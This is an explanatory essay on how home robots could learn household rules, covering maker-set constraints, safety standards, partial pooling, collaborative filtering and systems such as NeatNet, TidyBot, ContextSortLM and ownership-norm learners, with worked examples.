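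OpenAI's guidance on danger also assumes a system that mostly talks. If a user on a video call walks away from a lit stove, the model should stay quiet until black smoke rises from the pan. If someone is loitering outside, it should tell the user how to get help rather than call the police itself. A robot with arms could turn the stove off, so its maker has to decide when it may. OpenAI tells its models to default to inaction when two root-level principles conflict. Inaction is usually safe for a chatbot, but less so for a robot holding a pan of hot oil.

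Anthropic sets a few "hard constraints" on high-stakes behaviour for its Claude models, but otherwise prefers to explain its reasons and let the model use judgment. The company says strict rules are more predictable and easier to test, but can produce bad results in situations nobody foresaw. Its constitution lets businesses that build on Claude adjust the model's defaults, and lets users adjust them further within the limits those businesses set. It also gives users some protections that a business can't remove, such as a referral to emergency services when a life is at risk. A grandmother who didn't buy the robot and doesn't control its settings could need similar protections from her own family's rules.

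A company may also fix rules for its own benefit. The legal scholar Yuval Shany reads Claude's constitution as generally putting Anthropic's interests above those of users, though he credits the company with being open about it (Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*). OpenAI also lists protecting itself from legal and reputational harm among the goals of its Model Spec. A robot maker might forbid customers to switch off video uploads and call it a safety rule. The working order of priority does not include a company's commercial interests, so a family should at least be able to find out whether a fixed rule protects people or the maker.

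### Rules written for robots

In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers led by Pierre Sermanet worked on written rules for robots and built a test called ASIMOV. It tests "semantic safety", which means avoiding harms that a robot can foresee only by understanding a situation. For example, a collision sensor won't stop a robot from storing bleach in a lemonade bottle. Some of the test's situations come from hospital injury reports.

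They also generated "constitutions", lists of written rules that a model consults before judging an action. Their auto-amending method finds situations where a rule would give the wrong answer and rewrites the rule, which tended to make the rules more general. With the best generated constitution, a model's judgments matched people's in 84.3% of cases, a higher rate than with human-written constitutions or none.

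Models have improved a great deal since early 2025, but the result shows that a model can misjudge whether a fixed rule applies even when the family can't change its wording. At 84.3% accuracy, that would happen in about one in every six cases. The study's starting point, Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, has a gap that matters in homes too. The laws put avoiding harm above obeying orders, but they treat a guest's order exactly like the owner's.

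Engineers can make a rule more dependable by building it into the motors and controllers, and safety standards mainly apply at that level. The current international standard is ISO 13482, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014). It covers robots that fetch and carry, robots that physically assist people and robots that transport them. Its replacement, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was a final draft awaiting formal approval in June 2026.

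In a 2024 draft of the new edition, ISO sets requirements for speed, force, stopping and the spaces where a robot may operate, and adds a section on cybersecurity and data privacy. These duties fall on the manufacturer and supplier, so a household has no say in them. The draft defines "allowed contact" as contact that the manufacturer permits. ISO standards are voluntary, but the draft includes annexes that relate its requirements to European machinery law, which is binding.

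The draft excludes cleaning robots that other standards cover, which probably leaves out an ordinary robot vacuum. The example family's robot also fetches and tidies, so it would probably be covered. ISO limits the draft's scope mainly to human safety, and the research has a similar focus. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, with less on cybersecurity, standards or social and ethical questions. A robot that met every limit on force and speed could still block the grandmother's way to the door.

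Even the physical limits may not suit everyone in a home. In the 2014 edition, ISO noted that later versions might include more complete figures for children, older people and pregnant women. The 2024 draft still warns designers who use certain older standards to check whether the numbers suit elderly people and children. A grip that is safe on a father's arm could bruise a grandmother's, so a maker that sets one fixed limit for every home has to set it low enough to be safe for her.

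## How much evidence should move a system off its default

A family can change an adjustable default by telling the robot what they want. Often nobody says anything, and the robot has to go by what it observes, such as a loaf in the fridge on Monday or a parent switching off the vacuum at six. A single observation might reflect a household rule or mean nothing. The robot will over-personalize if it changes its behaviour after every observation, and under-personalize if it waits for months of them.

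Partial pooling is a standard statistical method for this kind of problem. It estimates a household's rule by combining evidence from that household with what the maker knows about other households, weighting each source by how informative it is.

### Partial pooling

As Gelman, Hill and Yajima explain in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* (2009), partial pooling is a compromise between two extremes. Complete pooling assumes every home is the same and uses the average of them all. No pooling uses only each home's own data, even if that means a single observation.

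For something a robot can measure, such as the latest hour at which a household accepts vacuuming, the partially pooled estimate is a weighted average:

estimate = w × (this home's average) + (1 − w) × (average of all homes)

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

Here n is the number of observations in this home. The variance within a home, σ², measures how much its observations differ from one another. The variance between homes, τ², measures how much homes really differ from each other. The square roots, σ and τ, express the same spreads in hours.

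The weight w is the home's share of the total precision of two sources, the home's own average and the average of all homes, where precision is 1 divided by variance. The average of n observations from the home has a variance of σ²/n, so its precision is n/σ². The average of all homes, used as a guess about one home, is typically off by τ, so its precision is 1/τ².

Suppose a robot's maker has found that the latest acceptable vacuuming hour averages 21:00 across homes, and uses that as the default. Homes differ by about an hour and a half (τ = 1.5). Within one home the hour at which somebody objects varies by about an hour from day to day (σ = 1), because a baby naps late or a parent is on the phone. A couple buy the robot and stop it on two evenings, at 17:50 and 18:10, which averages 18:00. Then

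w = 2.25 / (2.25 + 0.5) ≈ 0.82

and the estimate is 0.82 of the way from 21:00 to 18:00, or about 18:33. Two observations have moved the robot most of the way to the couple's own hour.

If homes differed little, the same two observations would barely move the system off its default. The table compares the example with a population in which τ is only 15 minutes, assuming the couple's observations keep averaging 18:00.

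| Observations | Estimate if homes differ a lot (τ = 1.5 h) | Estimate if homes differ little (τ = 0.25 h) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21:00 | 21:00 |
| 1 | 18:55 | 20:49 |
| 2 | 18:33 | 20:40 |
| 5 | 18:15 | 20:17 |
| 10 | 18:08 | 19:51 |

The caution in the right-hand column is reasonable early on. If nearly every home accepts vacuuming until about nine, and one household twice stops the vacuum earlier, the cause is probably temporary. By the tenth early stop, the maker should suspect that homes differ more than it thought.

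Gelman and colleagues give a real example of strong pooling, from experiments at eight New Jersey high schools that coached pupils for the SAT, an American university entrance exam. Separate estimates of the benefit ranged from −3 to 28 points. Because there was little evidence that the true benefit differed between schools, partial pooling narrowed the range to between 5 and 11 points.

They also simulated schools whose true effects differed only slightly. When they analysed each school separately, they found at least one statistically significant difference between schools in 47% of simulations, and more than a third of the significant differences pointed the wrong way. With partial pooling, they found such a difference in only 5% of simulations. A home robot that tracks several hundred objects faces the same danger on a larger scale. Some objects will turn up in odd places by chance, and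 without pooling the robot will infer family rules that don't exist.

Pooling can produce poor estimates for unusual families, though. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation*, Liu and Zhang (2026) used people's earlier purchases to predict which yogurts they would buy. A model pretrained on many synthetic datasets predicted better than a standard form of partial pooling, which assumes that tastes follow a bell curve. Its advantage was largest for people with 10 to 40 recorded purchases, the range in which Liu and Zhang say standard pooling most distorts estimates for atypical consumers.

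The bell-curve assumption would give poor estimates when homes fall into distinct groups. Suppose half of homes want quiet from 19:00 and the other half from 23:00. The average is 21:00, which suits nobody. If a family stops the robot once, at 19:00, it almost certainly belongs to the early group, and the robot should adopt 19:00. The formula above would give 19:24, because it pulls the estimate towards the average.

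### Yes-or-no rules

Many household rules are a choice between two options. Suppose at any given moment 80% of homes have their bread in a cupboard and 20% in the fridge. Two different populations could produce those figures. In one, families have firm habits, so most homes nearly always use the cupboard and a minority nearly always use the fridge. In the other, habits are mixed, and a typical family keeps its bread in the cupboard four days out of five and in the fridge otherwise.

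A Beta(a, b) distribution can describe either population. Here a and b work like imaginary earlier sightings, a in the cupboard and b in the fridge. They form the robot's prior, which is what it assumes before it has seen anything in the home. Each real sighting adds 1 to the matching number, and the chance that the next loaf will be in the cupboard is a/(a + b).

| | Firm habits: Beta(0.4, 0.1) | Mixed habits: Beta(8, 2) |
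|---|---|---|
| Chance of cupboard before any sighting | 0.4/0.5 = 80% | 8/10 = 80% |
| After one sighting in the fridge | 0.4/1.5 = 27% | 8/11 = 73% |
| After two sightings in the fridge | 0.4/2.5 = 16% | 8/12 = 67% |

If families have firm habits, one loaf in the fridge is strong evidence that this family keeps its bread there. It is much weaker evidence if habits are mixed, and the robot would then have to see bread in the fridge 20 times in a row before the chance of finding it in the cupboard fell to 27%.

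The spread between homes therefore matters as much as the average, and a maker that knows only the average can't tell how fast its robot should learn. Researchers have to observe the same homes more than once to measure the spread. The survey behind Housekeep asked people where things belong, but not how consistently they put them there, so it could supply the 80% figure but couldn't show which of the two columns applies.

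The robot also has to count its observations properly. If it passes the fridge ten times in an afternoon and nobody has touched the loaf, it has made only one observation. It shouldn't count loaves it put away itself, either. In the example household nobody bothers to move a misplaced loaf, so a robot that counted its own work would mistake its default for the family's habit.

### When to override

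Even a good estimate of what a household does is not enough to decide what the robot should do, because the two possible mistakes may not be equally bad. Let p be the probability that the household has its own rule. Let U be the cost of under-personalizing, which the household pays if the robot keeps to the default and the rule exists. Let O be the cost of over-personalizing, which it pays if the robot leaves the default and the rule does not exist. The robot should override when staying has the higher expected cost:

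p × U > (1 − p) × O

This is the same as requiring p to be greater than O/(O + U). The costs in this table are illustrative.

| Possible rule | Cost of wrongly keeping the default (U) | Cost of wrongly leaving it (O) | Override when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bread goes in the fridge | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| No vacuuming after eight | 10 (wakes a baby) | 1 (crumbs until morning) | 9% |
| The robot may let couriers in | 1 (a missed parcel) | 50 (a stranger in the hall) | 98% |

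If families have firm habits, seeing the bread in the fridge once justifies a change, since there is then a 73% chance that this family keeps its bread there. If habits are mixed, the chance that the next loaf will be in the fridge is only 27%, and the robot should keep using the cupboard. But a 27% chance that a baby is asleep is ample reason not to vacuum.

The robot should also consider how bad each kind of error is when it estimates a time of day. In the vacuuming example, the estimate of 18:33 has a standard deviation of about 38 minutes. If each hour of vacuuming too late is four times as bad as each hour of stopping too early, the robot should pick a stopping time with a 20% chance of being too late, which is about 18:00, half an hour before its best guess.

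The calculation differs for habits and norms. Observing where a family keeps its bread provides evidence of prevalence, which raises p, while any sign that the family demands compliance raises U. A robot can therefore need less evidence to follow a norm than to follow a habit, provided that following the norm by mistake does little harm.

The robot can also ask. Asking is worthwhile when the disruption is smaller than the expected harm from acting on its best guess, so it makes sense to ask about couriers but not about every loaf of bread.

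The harm from a mistake is harder to estimate than its probability. If a grandmother minds the robot's mistakes but doesn't complain, a maker that counts only complaints will set U too low for her.

### Collaborative filtering

By 2015, roboticists were using other people's answers to fill gaps in what a robot knew about one person. In *Collaborative Filtering for Predicting User Preferences for Organizing Objects*, Abdo, Stachniss and colleagues (2015) borrowed a method that online shops use to recommend products. They asked 1,284 people whether they would put pairs of groceries, such as pasta and rice, on the same shelf. Each person rated only 28 to 36 of the 179 pairs, and the software had to predict the rest. Opinions were divided, with 48% of the answers "no", 29% "maybe" and 23% "yes".

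The software predicted person j's rating of pair i by adding four terms:

rating = μ + bᵢ + bⱼ + sᵢ·tⱼ

μ is the average of all ratings. The term bᵢ is how much higher or lower than average people rate that pair, and bⱼ is how much higher or lower this person rates pairs in general. The last term measures how well the pair suits the person's tastes. It multiplies three numbers for the pair by three numbers for the person and adds the results. The software worked out all these numbers from the ratings, and pairs that people treated alike ended up with similar ones. Coffee and honey, for example, came out close to tea and sugar.

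A penalty λ discourages large values. For a customer who has rated nothing, bⱼ and tⱼ are zero, so the prediction is the average rating for that pair. The customer's own ratings then move the prediction away from that average. Liu and Zhang explain that this kind of penalty is mathematically equivalent to partial pooling. In a simplified version with only the personal term bⱼ, the weight on a person's own n ratings is n/(n + λ/2), which is the formula for w with λ/2 in place of σ²/τ².

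Abdo and colleagues set λ at 0.01, a light penalty. Most of the pooling probably came from describing each person's tastes with three numbers. With up to 15, the software matched the known ratings more closely but predicted the missing ones less well, especially for people who had given few answers. A robot that models a family in finer detail therefore needs more evidence about it.

With 20 of a person's ratings, the method reached an F-score of 0.63, where 1 would mean perfect predictions. Predicting the average person's answer scored 0.45. The method scored 0.60 with eight questions that covered a range of tastes, but needed at least 12 random questions to do as well.

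When some people say yes and others say no, the average is "maybe", so the average-based method found only 19% of the true "yes" answers, while collaborative filtering found 49%. Both methods rarely made the worst kind of mistake, predicting "yes" for "no" or the reverse (about 2.5% of predictions for each). The main benefit of collaborative filtering was that it predicted "yes" or "no" rather than "maybe" more often when people had a clear preference.

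### NeatNet

A robot laying a table has to choose exact positions, not just a shelf or a box. *My House, My Rules* (Kapelyukh and Johns, 2021) introduces NeatNet, a neural network that learns how a person arranges a scene and then arranges other objects in the same style.

NeatNet's encoder compresses the names and positions of the objects in a scene the user has tidied into a short list of numbers, the user's preference vector. Its decoder takes that vector and a list of objects and predicts a position for each one. Because the vector is too short to store every position, the network has to find traits that affect many objects at once, such as whether the person lays a table left-handed. If the user has tidied several scenes, NeatNet averages the vectors from all of them.

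During training, the network minimises

(error in the predicted positions)² + β × KL

The encoder produces a range of plausible vectors rather than a single one. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far that range is from a standard bell curve centred on zero, and a vector of zeros stands for a neutral user. The second term therefore pulls everybody towards the average user, and β sets how strongly. Kapelyukh and Johns used a β of 0.08 for abstract scenes of coloured shapes and lowered it to 0.01 for dining tables and office desks, to let the network tailor those more closely to the individual.

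The pull resembles partial pooling, but the researchers chose β themselves. The equivalent quantity in the formula for w depends on how much homes differ and how consistent each one is, and a maker can measure both. A maker using NeatNet would have to find a β that works across all its customers.

The researchers collected arrangements from 75 people, who each spent about five minutes dragging objects around in a web simulator. They trained NeatNet on data from 67 people and tested it on the other eight. In one test, they hid one object from a test user's dining table and measured how far NeatNet's predicted position was from the true one. They compared this with predicting the average position that the training users had chosen.

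| Hidden object | Error using the average position (cm) | NeatNet's error (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Cup | 11.42 | 5.72 |
| Fork | 15.06 | 1.18 |
| Knife | 13.48 | 1.44 |
| Plate | 1.64 | 1.96 |
| All four | 10.40 | 2.58 |

The improvement came from the objects people disagree about. Nearly everyone puts the plate in the same place, so the average position was slightly better than NeatNet's personalized guess. People differ over which side the fork and knife go on, so averaging their preferences probably put the cutlery where nobody wanted it. Left-handed and right-handed users formed separate clusters in the network's map of preferences.

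In another test, NeatNet rearranged a scene it had already seen the user tidy, and the user scored the result for tidiness from 0 to 10. NeatNet's arrangements averaged 8.76, exact copies of the user's own arrangement averaged 8.51, and NeatNet without the preference vector scored 3.63. Kapelyukh and Johns suggest that people place objects a little carelessly, and that the network corrects these slips using what it has learned from others. This is a reason to combine a person's own example with data from other people.

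Eight people are too few to establish that second result. Their scores varied by about a point, so each average is uncertain by roughly 0.4, which is more than the gap between 8.76 and 8.51. On the office desk, the exact copy scored higher (9.18 against 8.90). The fork and knife results are much more convincing because the differences are many times larger than the variation. But all of these tests took place in a simulator, and how people move cups on a screen for a few minutes may not reflect how they keep their kitchens.

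### TidyBot and the consistency of real people

Collaborative filtering and NeatNet both need a database of other users. *TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova and colleagues, 2023) replaces that database with the general knowledge of a large language model. A user might tell the robot that yellow shirts and white socks go in the drawer, while dark purple and black shirts go in the closet. The model summarises these examples as a rule that light-coloured clothes go in the drawer and dark ones in the closet, then uses it to assign a pair of black socks to the closet.

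Wu and colleagues tested this on 96 written scenarios, with two examples for each drawer, shelf or other container. The model put 91.2% of new objects in the right place, compared with 78.5% when it didn't write a summary and 45.6% when it had no examples. A real robot using the method put away 85% of the objects in its test rooms.

A summary helps because it captures a reason that also applies to other objects. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (2025) proposes four such reasons for where people put things: practicality of the space, convenience and habit, keeping related things together, and common sense. If a robot can tell which one explains a placement, one example is evidence about many objects.

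TidyBot in effect gives the user's examples full weight, as if σ were zero. That suits its test, in which each set of examples follows a sorting rule. Real people are less consistent, as Ramachandruni and Chernova found in *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (2025). They hired 72 people online to organise a simulated pantry, fridge, bathroom cabinet, dresser or display shelf. Each person arranged six sets of objects in the same furniture. The resulting test, PARSEC, covers 93 kinds of object and 15 pieces or groups of furniture.

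For one fridge, the researchers compared five of these people with two invented personas who followed fixed rules such as "put produce on the middle shelf". The real people were less consistent from one arrangement to the next and differed from each other in more varied ways. In the formula, both σ and τ are larger for real people than for the rule-followers that researchers often use in tests. A robot needs more observations to learn a real person's habits, but it gains more from learning them.

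Ramachandruni and Chernova designed ContextSortLM for such people. A language model extracts rules from each of a person's past arrangements and merges them into one list, which can give an object several acceptable places. To put away the peanut butter, the system checks this list and what is already on the shelves.

ContextSortLM chose the same place as the user for 59% of objects. A version of TidyBot that learned from one randomly chosen arrangement matched the user for 44%, and NeatNet and collaborative filtering each did so for 28%. Ramachandruni and Chernova attribute NeatNet's low score to having little training data for each piece of furniture. Collaborative filtering did poorly even when it learned from many kinds of furniture. They think this is because it compares objects only in pairs and so misses the wider context. NeatNet's result suggests that pooling can need data from many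 comparable homes, which a new manufacturer won't have, though neither explanation means that pooling itself is a mistake.

A score of 59% may also understate how useful the system would be. When 108 online raters compared arrangements made by four systems with a user's past arrangements, they tolerated most variations and gave few systems clearly different ranks. They objected, though, to irrelevant items in places with a purpose, such as the vegetable drawer or an easily reached shelf. The raters were judging for somebody else, so the users themselves might have been stricter, but the pattern supports weighing mistakes by how serious they are as well as counting them.

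If a user once leaves a coffee mug in the fridge, ContextSortLM can treat the slip as a preference. Partial pooling is meant to prevent this by accounting for how rarely households keep mugs in the fridge, so the robot needs more evidence before it starts putting them there.

### Systems from 2026

*Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (Collin and Ayub, 2026) describes APOLLO, a system that learns from the household first and uses general knowledge only when the household's data leaves the choice uncertain. It trains a small model from scratch for each user and room, using a handful of that user's past arrangements and no data from anyone else. The model assigns a probability to each place an object could go. If the top two probabilities are close, the system passes the decision to a language model.

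On PARSEC, the small model alone matched ContextSortLM at 59%, and the combination reached 61% while sending only 23% of objects to the language model. Five past arrangements of the same furniture apparently provided enough household data to match a language model's common sense. The two-point gain from combining them is less certain, because the researchers chose the cut-off for "close" by trying values on existing predictions. The language model was GPT-4, from 2023, and current models may do considerably better.

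APOLLO can also decide to leave an object alone. Collin and Ayub tested this on a synthetic set of rooms in which a language model simulated users with different habits, including one who keeps very little on display. When the right choice was to leave an object where it was, the small model did so 56% of the time and ContextSortLM 22%. When an object needed to be moved, ContextSortLM found the right place more often (30% against 17%). Because the users were simulated, these figures are a weak guide to real families, but a robot that must put everything somewhere will move things that the household wanted left alone.

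APOLLO switches between two sources of knowledge, whereas Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When to Personalize Household Object Search*, blend them. Their system, PerSim, predicts which room a lost object is in:

prediction = α × (personal prediction) + (1 − α) × (population prediction)

The weight α depends on how fixed an object's place is, which 200 people rated from 1 (random) to 5 (fixed). For objects that average 4.3 or more, such as toothbrushes and pillows, α is 0 and the system uses only the population's habits. For objects that average 3.8 or less, such as phones and water bottles, α is 1. It falls steadily from 1 to 0 as the average rises from 3.8 to 4.3.

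In simulation, personal predictions raised accuracy for movable objects from 47.8% to 61.0% and lowered it for fixed ones from 78.4% to 78.0%. But a language model trained on the survey answers generated the simulated households, so the test partly measures how well one model recovers patterns produced by another. When people compared personal and population predictions without knowing which was which, they usually preferred the population prediction, even for movable objects. Excluding ties, they chose the personal prediction 36% of the time for movable objects and 28% for fixed ones.

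PerSim bases its personal predictions on a ten-question personality test rather than on observations of the household, so they are closer to CARESSES's first guesses based on culture than to evidence about a particular home. Its α also stays the same however long the robot has lived with a family, while w rises with every observation.

The rating behind α may also mislead a robot, because different households can keep the same object in different fixed places. One family might always hang its spare key inside the boiler cupboard while the neighbours always keep theirs in a teapot. Both would rate the key's place as fixed, so PerSim would use the population's guess, even though the robot could have learned where the family keeps its key by looking in the boiler cupboard once.

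## Learning rules from instructions, corrections and observation

A household rule depends on what people demand of each other as well as on what they do, so a robot can't observe it directly. Prohibitions are especially hard to observe because there is nothing to see when people obey them. If nobody vacuums after nine, the family may have a rule against it, or nobody may feel like vacuuming then.

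Suppose the parent in the example household who sends the robot into the teenager's room for laundry is the mother, and she does all of the family's washing. After a year of watching, the robot can predict fairly confidently that she will do next week's load too, but it can't explain why. Her doing the washing is a preference if she likes it or trusts nobody else with the woollens, and a household norm if the others expect it of her and complain to her when they run out of socks. She may also resent it, and an unfair burden can still be a norm because the definition doesn't require norms to be fair.

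A robot can learn more about a household's rules from unusual weeks than from ordinary ones. For example, the mother may usually do the washing. If the father does it without comment while she is away, probably nobody demands that she do it. If the basket overflows until she gets back and the teenager then asks her for clean shirts, the family seems to expect it of her. But the robot could watch for years without finding out whether she thinks the arrangement is fair.

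### The risk of entrenching an unfair pattern

A robot that learns by observation could turn an arrangement nobody chose into a rule. If it learns that the mother does the laundry, it might carry every full basket to her, remind her when the machine finishes, and send the teenager to her for shirts. This would make it harder for anyone else to take over the laundry, and the robot would then collect more evidence for its rule.

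The family may not support the arrangement. Social scientists call it "pluralistic ignorance" when people keep following a norm that many of them privately dislike, because each assumes the others approve. The father might think she prefers to do the laundry, while she thinks he expects it. A robot that treated laundry as her job would seem to confirm both beliefs.

One reply is that a robot would again be imposing its maker's views on the family if it refused to follow patterns it considered unfair. It would also be judging from partial evidence, since the father may do all the cooking and drive the grandmother to her appointments. These are good reasons for the robot not to reassign chores on its own initiative, but they don't justify treating a habit as a rule.

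Designers could instead limit what a habit allows the robot to do. The robot could use the pattern to predict that the clean shirts are on the mother's ironing board, but not to decide whose job the washing is. When the cycle ends, it would leave the full basket by the machine and tell whoever is nearest. If the mother wants the reminders, she can ask for them in one sentence, so a family that is happy with the arrangement loses very little. But the same pressure that gave her the job might also lead her to say she doesn't mind it.

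### An ownership system that learns from corrections

Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2018), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, built a robot that learns rules mainly from what people tell it. They chose rules about ownership, which are useless to a robot that doesn't know whose things are whose. The robot therefore has to learn both at once, and it keeps three kinds of record:

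- A graph links each object to each person, with the probability that the person owns it. The probabilities for one object can add up to more than 1, because people share things.
- A list of permissions covers particular objects, such as "don't throw away this wallet".
- General rules consist of predicates, which are statements that can be true or false of an object, such as "Alexis owns it", "it is red" or "it is in this area".

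The researchers write a general rule in the form "forbid trash if ownedBy any", which means the robot must not throw away anything that somebody owns. If the robot is 75% sure that Alexis owns a wallet, the rule applies to the wallet with a strength of 0.75. The robot leaves the wallet alone if that strength is above a threshold the user has set. It may do anything that no rule or permission forbids.

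The researchers used coloured blocks, but suppose the system were in a home and the robot found the teenager's headphones on the sofa while tidying. It compares the headphones with objects whose owners it knows, using position, colour and the time each person last handled them, and estimates a 40% chance that they belong to the teenager. It has no rules yet, so it starts to put them in a drawer.

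Suppose a robot starts to move a teenager's headphones and the teenager says, "Don't, those are mine." The robot records that the teenager owns the headphones, that it must not move them, and that it must not move the teenager's other things. Learning a general rule from a single instruction is called one-shot learning. Before adopting the rule, the robot checks it against its existing permissions and narrows it if they conflict. Tan and colleagues justify narrowing the rule on the grounds that someone who says "don't touch my stuff" may be leaving out "while I'm using it", but almost never means everybody's stuff.

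The robot can also work out a rule that nobody has stated, which is called induction. Suppose people have stopped it from moving the headphones, a game controller and a sketchbook. It starts with the broadest possible rule, "never move anything", and adds conditions until the rule covers as few permitted objects as possible while still covering the latest forbidden one. "Never move anything the teenager owns" would work. If the teenager later lets the robot take a shirt from the laundry basket, it looks for a condition that sets the shirt apart, such as being in the basket, and makes an exception.

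A week later, the robot reaches for a different pair of headphones on the kitchen table, and the father says only, "Leave those." The robot has apparently broken a rule without knowing it, so it uses Bayes' rule to reconsider who owns them:

P(teenager owns them | father forbids it) = P(father forbids it | teenager owns them) × P(teenager owns them) / P(father forbids it)

Suppose the robot's estimate that the teenager owns this pair was also 40% before the father spoke. The first term on the right is 1, because the robot's rule forbids moving anything the teenager owns. If the robot has no other rule that could explain the father's words, the probability that he forbids moving the headphones is also 40%, and the probability that the teenager owns them becomes 0.4/0.4, or 100%. Now suppose the family also forbids moving anything that is charging, and the robot estimates a 30% chance that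 these headphones are. The denominator becomes 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.58, and the probability that the teenager owns them is 0.4/0.58, or 69%.

The jump to 100% is too confident. The father might just want the robot out of the way while he serves dinner, so a system for homes should assign some probability to reasons its rules don't cover. A surprising correction could also mean that the robot's rules are wrong, rather than its beliefs about ownership. Tan and colleagues use a simple cut-off to decide which to revise. If more than 10% of the permissions people have given conflict with the current rules, the robot looks for new rules. Otherwise, it revises its beliefs about who owns what.

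They tested the system in simulations with 20 blocks and three people. When the robot had permissions for half the blocks and knew who owned them all, its rules were right 94.5% of the time. That fell to 84.2% when it was unsure about ownership. A robot that assumed everything was allowed was right 58.3% of the time. In another test, the robot had to throw away every block the rules allowed, learning the rules from corrections as it went. It made 6.3 mistakes on average, against 15 for a robot that learned nothing. At that rate, a family would still have to correct it on nearly a third of the objects.

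In a demonstration, a real robot running the system refused Brawer's order to throw away a block it had classified as Tan's, but obeyed once Brawer claimed the block as his own. Anyone in the house could get rid of the teenager's headphones by claiming to own them. The system has no concept of borrowing either. Matthias Scheutz, one of Malle's co-authors, who was not involved in the work, says in Science News' *This robot learned not to mess with other people’s stuff* that it is an open question how well the approach would scale to more realistic settings.

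Newer systems deal better with borrowing. Hashimoto, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Is This?*, give a language model a history of who has used each object, so that a child at a computer doesn't automatically count as its owner. The robot lists plausible owners and asks only when the list is long. In a simulated home, it identified exactly the right owner or owners for 98.8% of objects. But the language model also receives each person's role and occupation, and the sample input lists the mother as a homemaker. The model could infer from that alone that the iron is hers, bringing back the laundry problem before the robot had observed anything.

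*COOL* (2026) describes a robot that learns ownership by watching who handles what over a long period, without asking. It worked in an office, and its developers plan to add clarifying questions.

### Inferring rules from what people give up

People mostly do what suits them, so if they keep passing up something they want, a shared rule may be the reason. Oldenburg and Tan (2024) use this idea in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* to let simulated agents learn rules just by watching each other.

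Suppose the teenager plays loud music in the evening and switches it off at nine. The robot starts with a 5% belief that the family has a rule against noise after nine. It assumes that the teenager would stop at nine on 90% of evenings if there were such a rule and on 10% if there weren't. Each evening the teenager does so therefore multiplies the odds of a rule by nine. The probability rises to 32% after one evening, 81% after two and 97% after three. If the parents turn down the television at nine, that also counts as evidence for the rule, because the method assumes that everyone shares one set of rules. A teenager who never played music would provide no evidence.

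Oldenburg and Tan tested the method in a game world where agents gather apples beside a river that slowly gets polluted. A newcomer watched three experienced agents who followed five rules. One rule banned taking apples from someone else's land, and another required agents in the cleaner role to clean the river once it was more than 30% dirty. The newcomer had to pick out the real rules from 68 candidates. After 300 steps it was confident about 83% of the real rules, but only 32% of the rules it was confident about were real.

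Some of these errors were near-duplicates of real rules, and others came from coincidence. The cleaners never let the river get more than 55% dirty, so the newcomer never saw agents move around when it was that dirty and concluded that moving was forbidden then. If everyone in a family is out on weekday mornings, a home robot could similarly decide that the family bans television at those times. The newcomer also doubted the real rule that farmers must pay their cleaner, because farmers had to run after the cleaner to do it.

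The method would probably treat doing the laundry as the mother's duty. Washing everyone's clothes takes her time, so self-interest doesn't explain it well, and "the mother does the laundry" has the same form as "cleaners clean the river". This might correctly describe what the family expects, but it wouldn't give the robot a reason to hold her to it.

Agents that learn this way can also create rules. When three new agents with no established rules watched each other and tried out tentative rules, they settled on a shared set, including many that served no purpose. Oldenburg and Tan made their agents reluctant to break rules, and they note that this reluctance can stabilise inefficient or even harmful rules. In a home with several machines, one robot could mistake another's guess for evidence of a rule, so a robot should learn household rules only from the people who live there.

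Language models have trouble with this kind of inference. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) placed models as newcomers in simulated cafés, shops and other places, each with a hidden and deliberately arbitrary rule, such as queuing in a zigzag. Anyone who broke the rule got a red X that everyone could see. After 200 steps of learning, Claude Opus 5 completed its tasks without breaking the rule in 55.3% of tests, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 44.0%. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the rule, its score rose to 90.7%.

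The models learned most from being penalised themselves, less from seeing others penalised, and almost nothing from watching others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed it had to keep its distance from members of other groups. It saw other agents break this supposed rule 173 times without penalty, but gave up the belief only after it was penalised for something else. A home robot that learned like this might not learn that it shouldn't vacuum after nine until it had done so and woken the grandmother.

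Telling a robot the rule works much better. *LUDIUS* (2026), a test of household robots' social skills, reports cases in which models adjusted to household rules stated in their instructions. It also reversed the rules in 11 scenarios to check that the models weren't just relying on common custom.

### Robots that ask

A robot can learn what people demand by asking, even when nobody has broken a rule. In *What am I allowed to do here?* (Ayub and Wagner, 2020), a Pepper humanoid robot visited ten rooms on a university campus, two each of bathrooms, classrooms, libraries, offices and kitchens. In each room it asked up to three yes-or-no questions about what it was allowed to do, such as walk around, talk loudly or watch through its camera.

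Pepper stores each answer as a range on a scale from 0 to 1. A "yes" gives [1, 1] and a "no" gives [0, 0]. Conflicting answers widen the range. Talking quietly was forbidden in the first library and allowed in the second, so the entry for libraries became [0, 0.5]. The width of the range shows that the answers disagree, which a single probability of 25% would not show.

The three questions took about ten seconds, but Pepper chose them at random. As a result, it never asked whether it could use its camera in an office or a classroom, which may matter more to people there than whether it can listen. An experimenter gave all the answers, so the study doesn't show how often real occupants would disagree.

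Patel and Chernova (2024), in *Robot Behavior Personalization from Sparse User Feedback*, studied whether the robot or the person should do a chore, which is the question the robot needs to ask about the laundry. They interviewed five people aged 65 to 85 about 74 to 85 household tasks each. For each task, participants chose whether the robot should do it now, do it later, remind them or do nothing. Their answers agreed only slightly more than chance would predict (an average kappa of 0.23). One participant was happy for the robot to mix cake batter because it could follow a recipe, while another was particular about cooking and wanted to do it personally.

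People's reasons help because they apply to other tasks. The researchers' system, TAACo, uses a language model to rate each task on concepts such as how fragile the objects are or how mundane the work is. It then learns which concepts matter to a particular person. After 40 answers from that person, it chose the right response to a new task 71% of the time. A system that learned rules about specific objects and activities was right 46% of the time, because few of its rules applied to new tasks. TAACo's accuracy fell to 64% when it wasn't trained on people's reasons.

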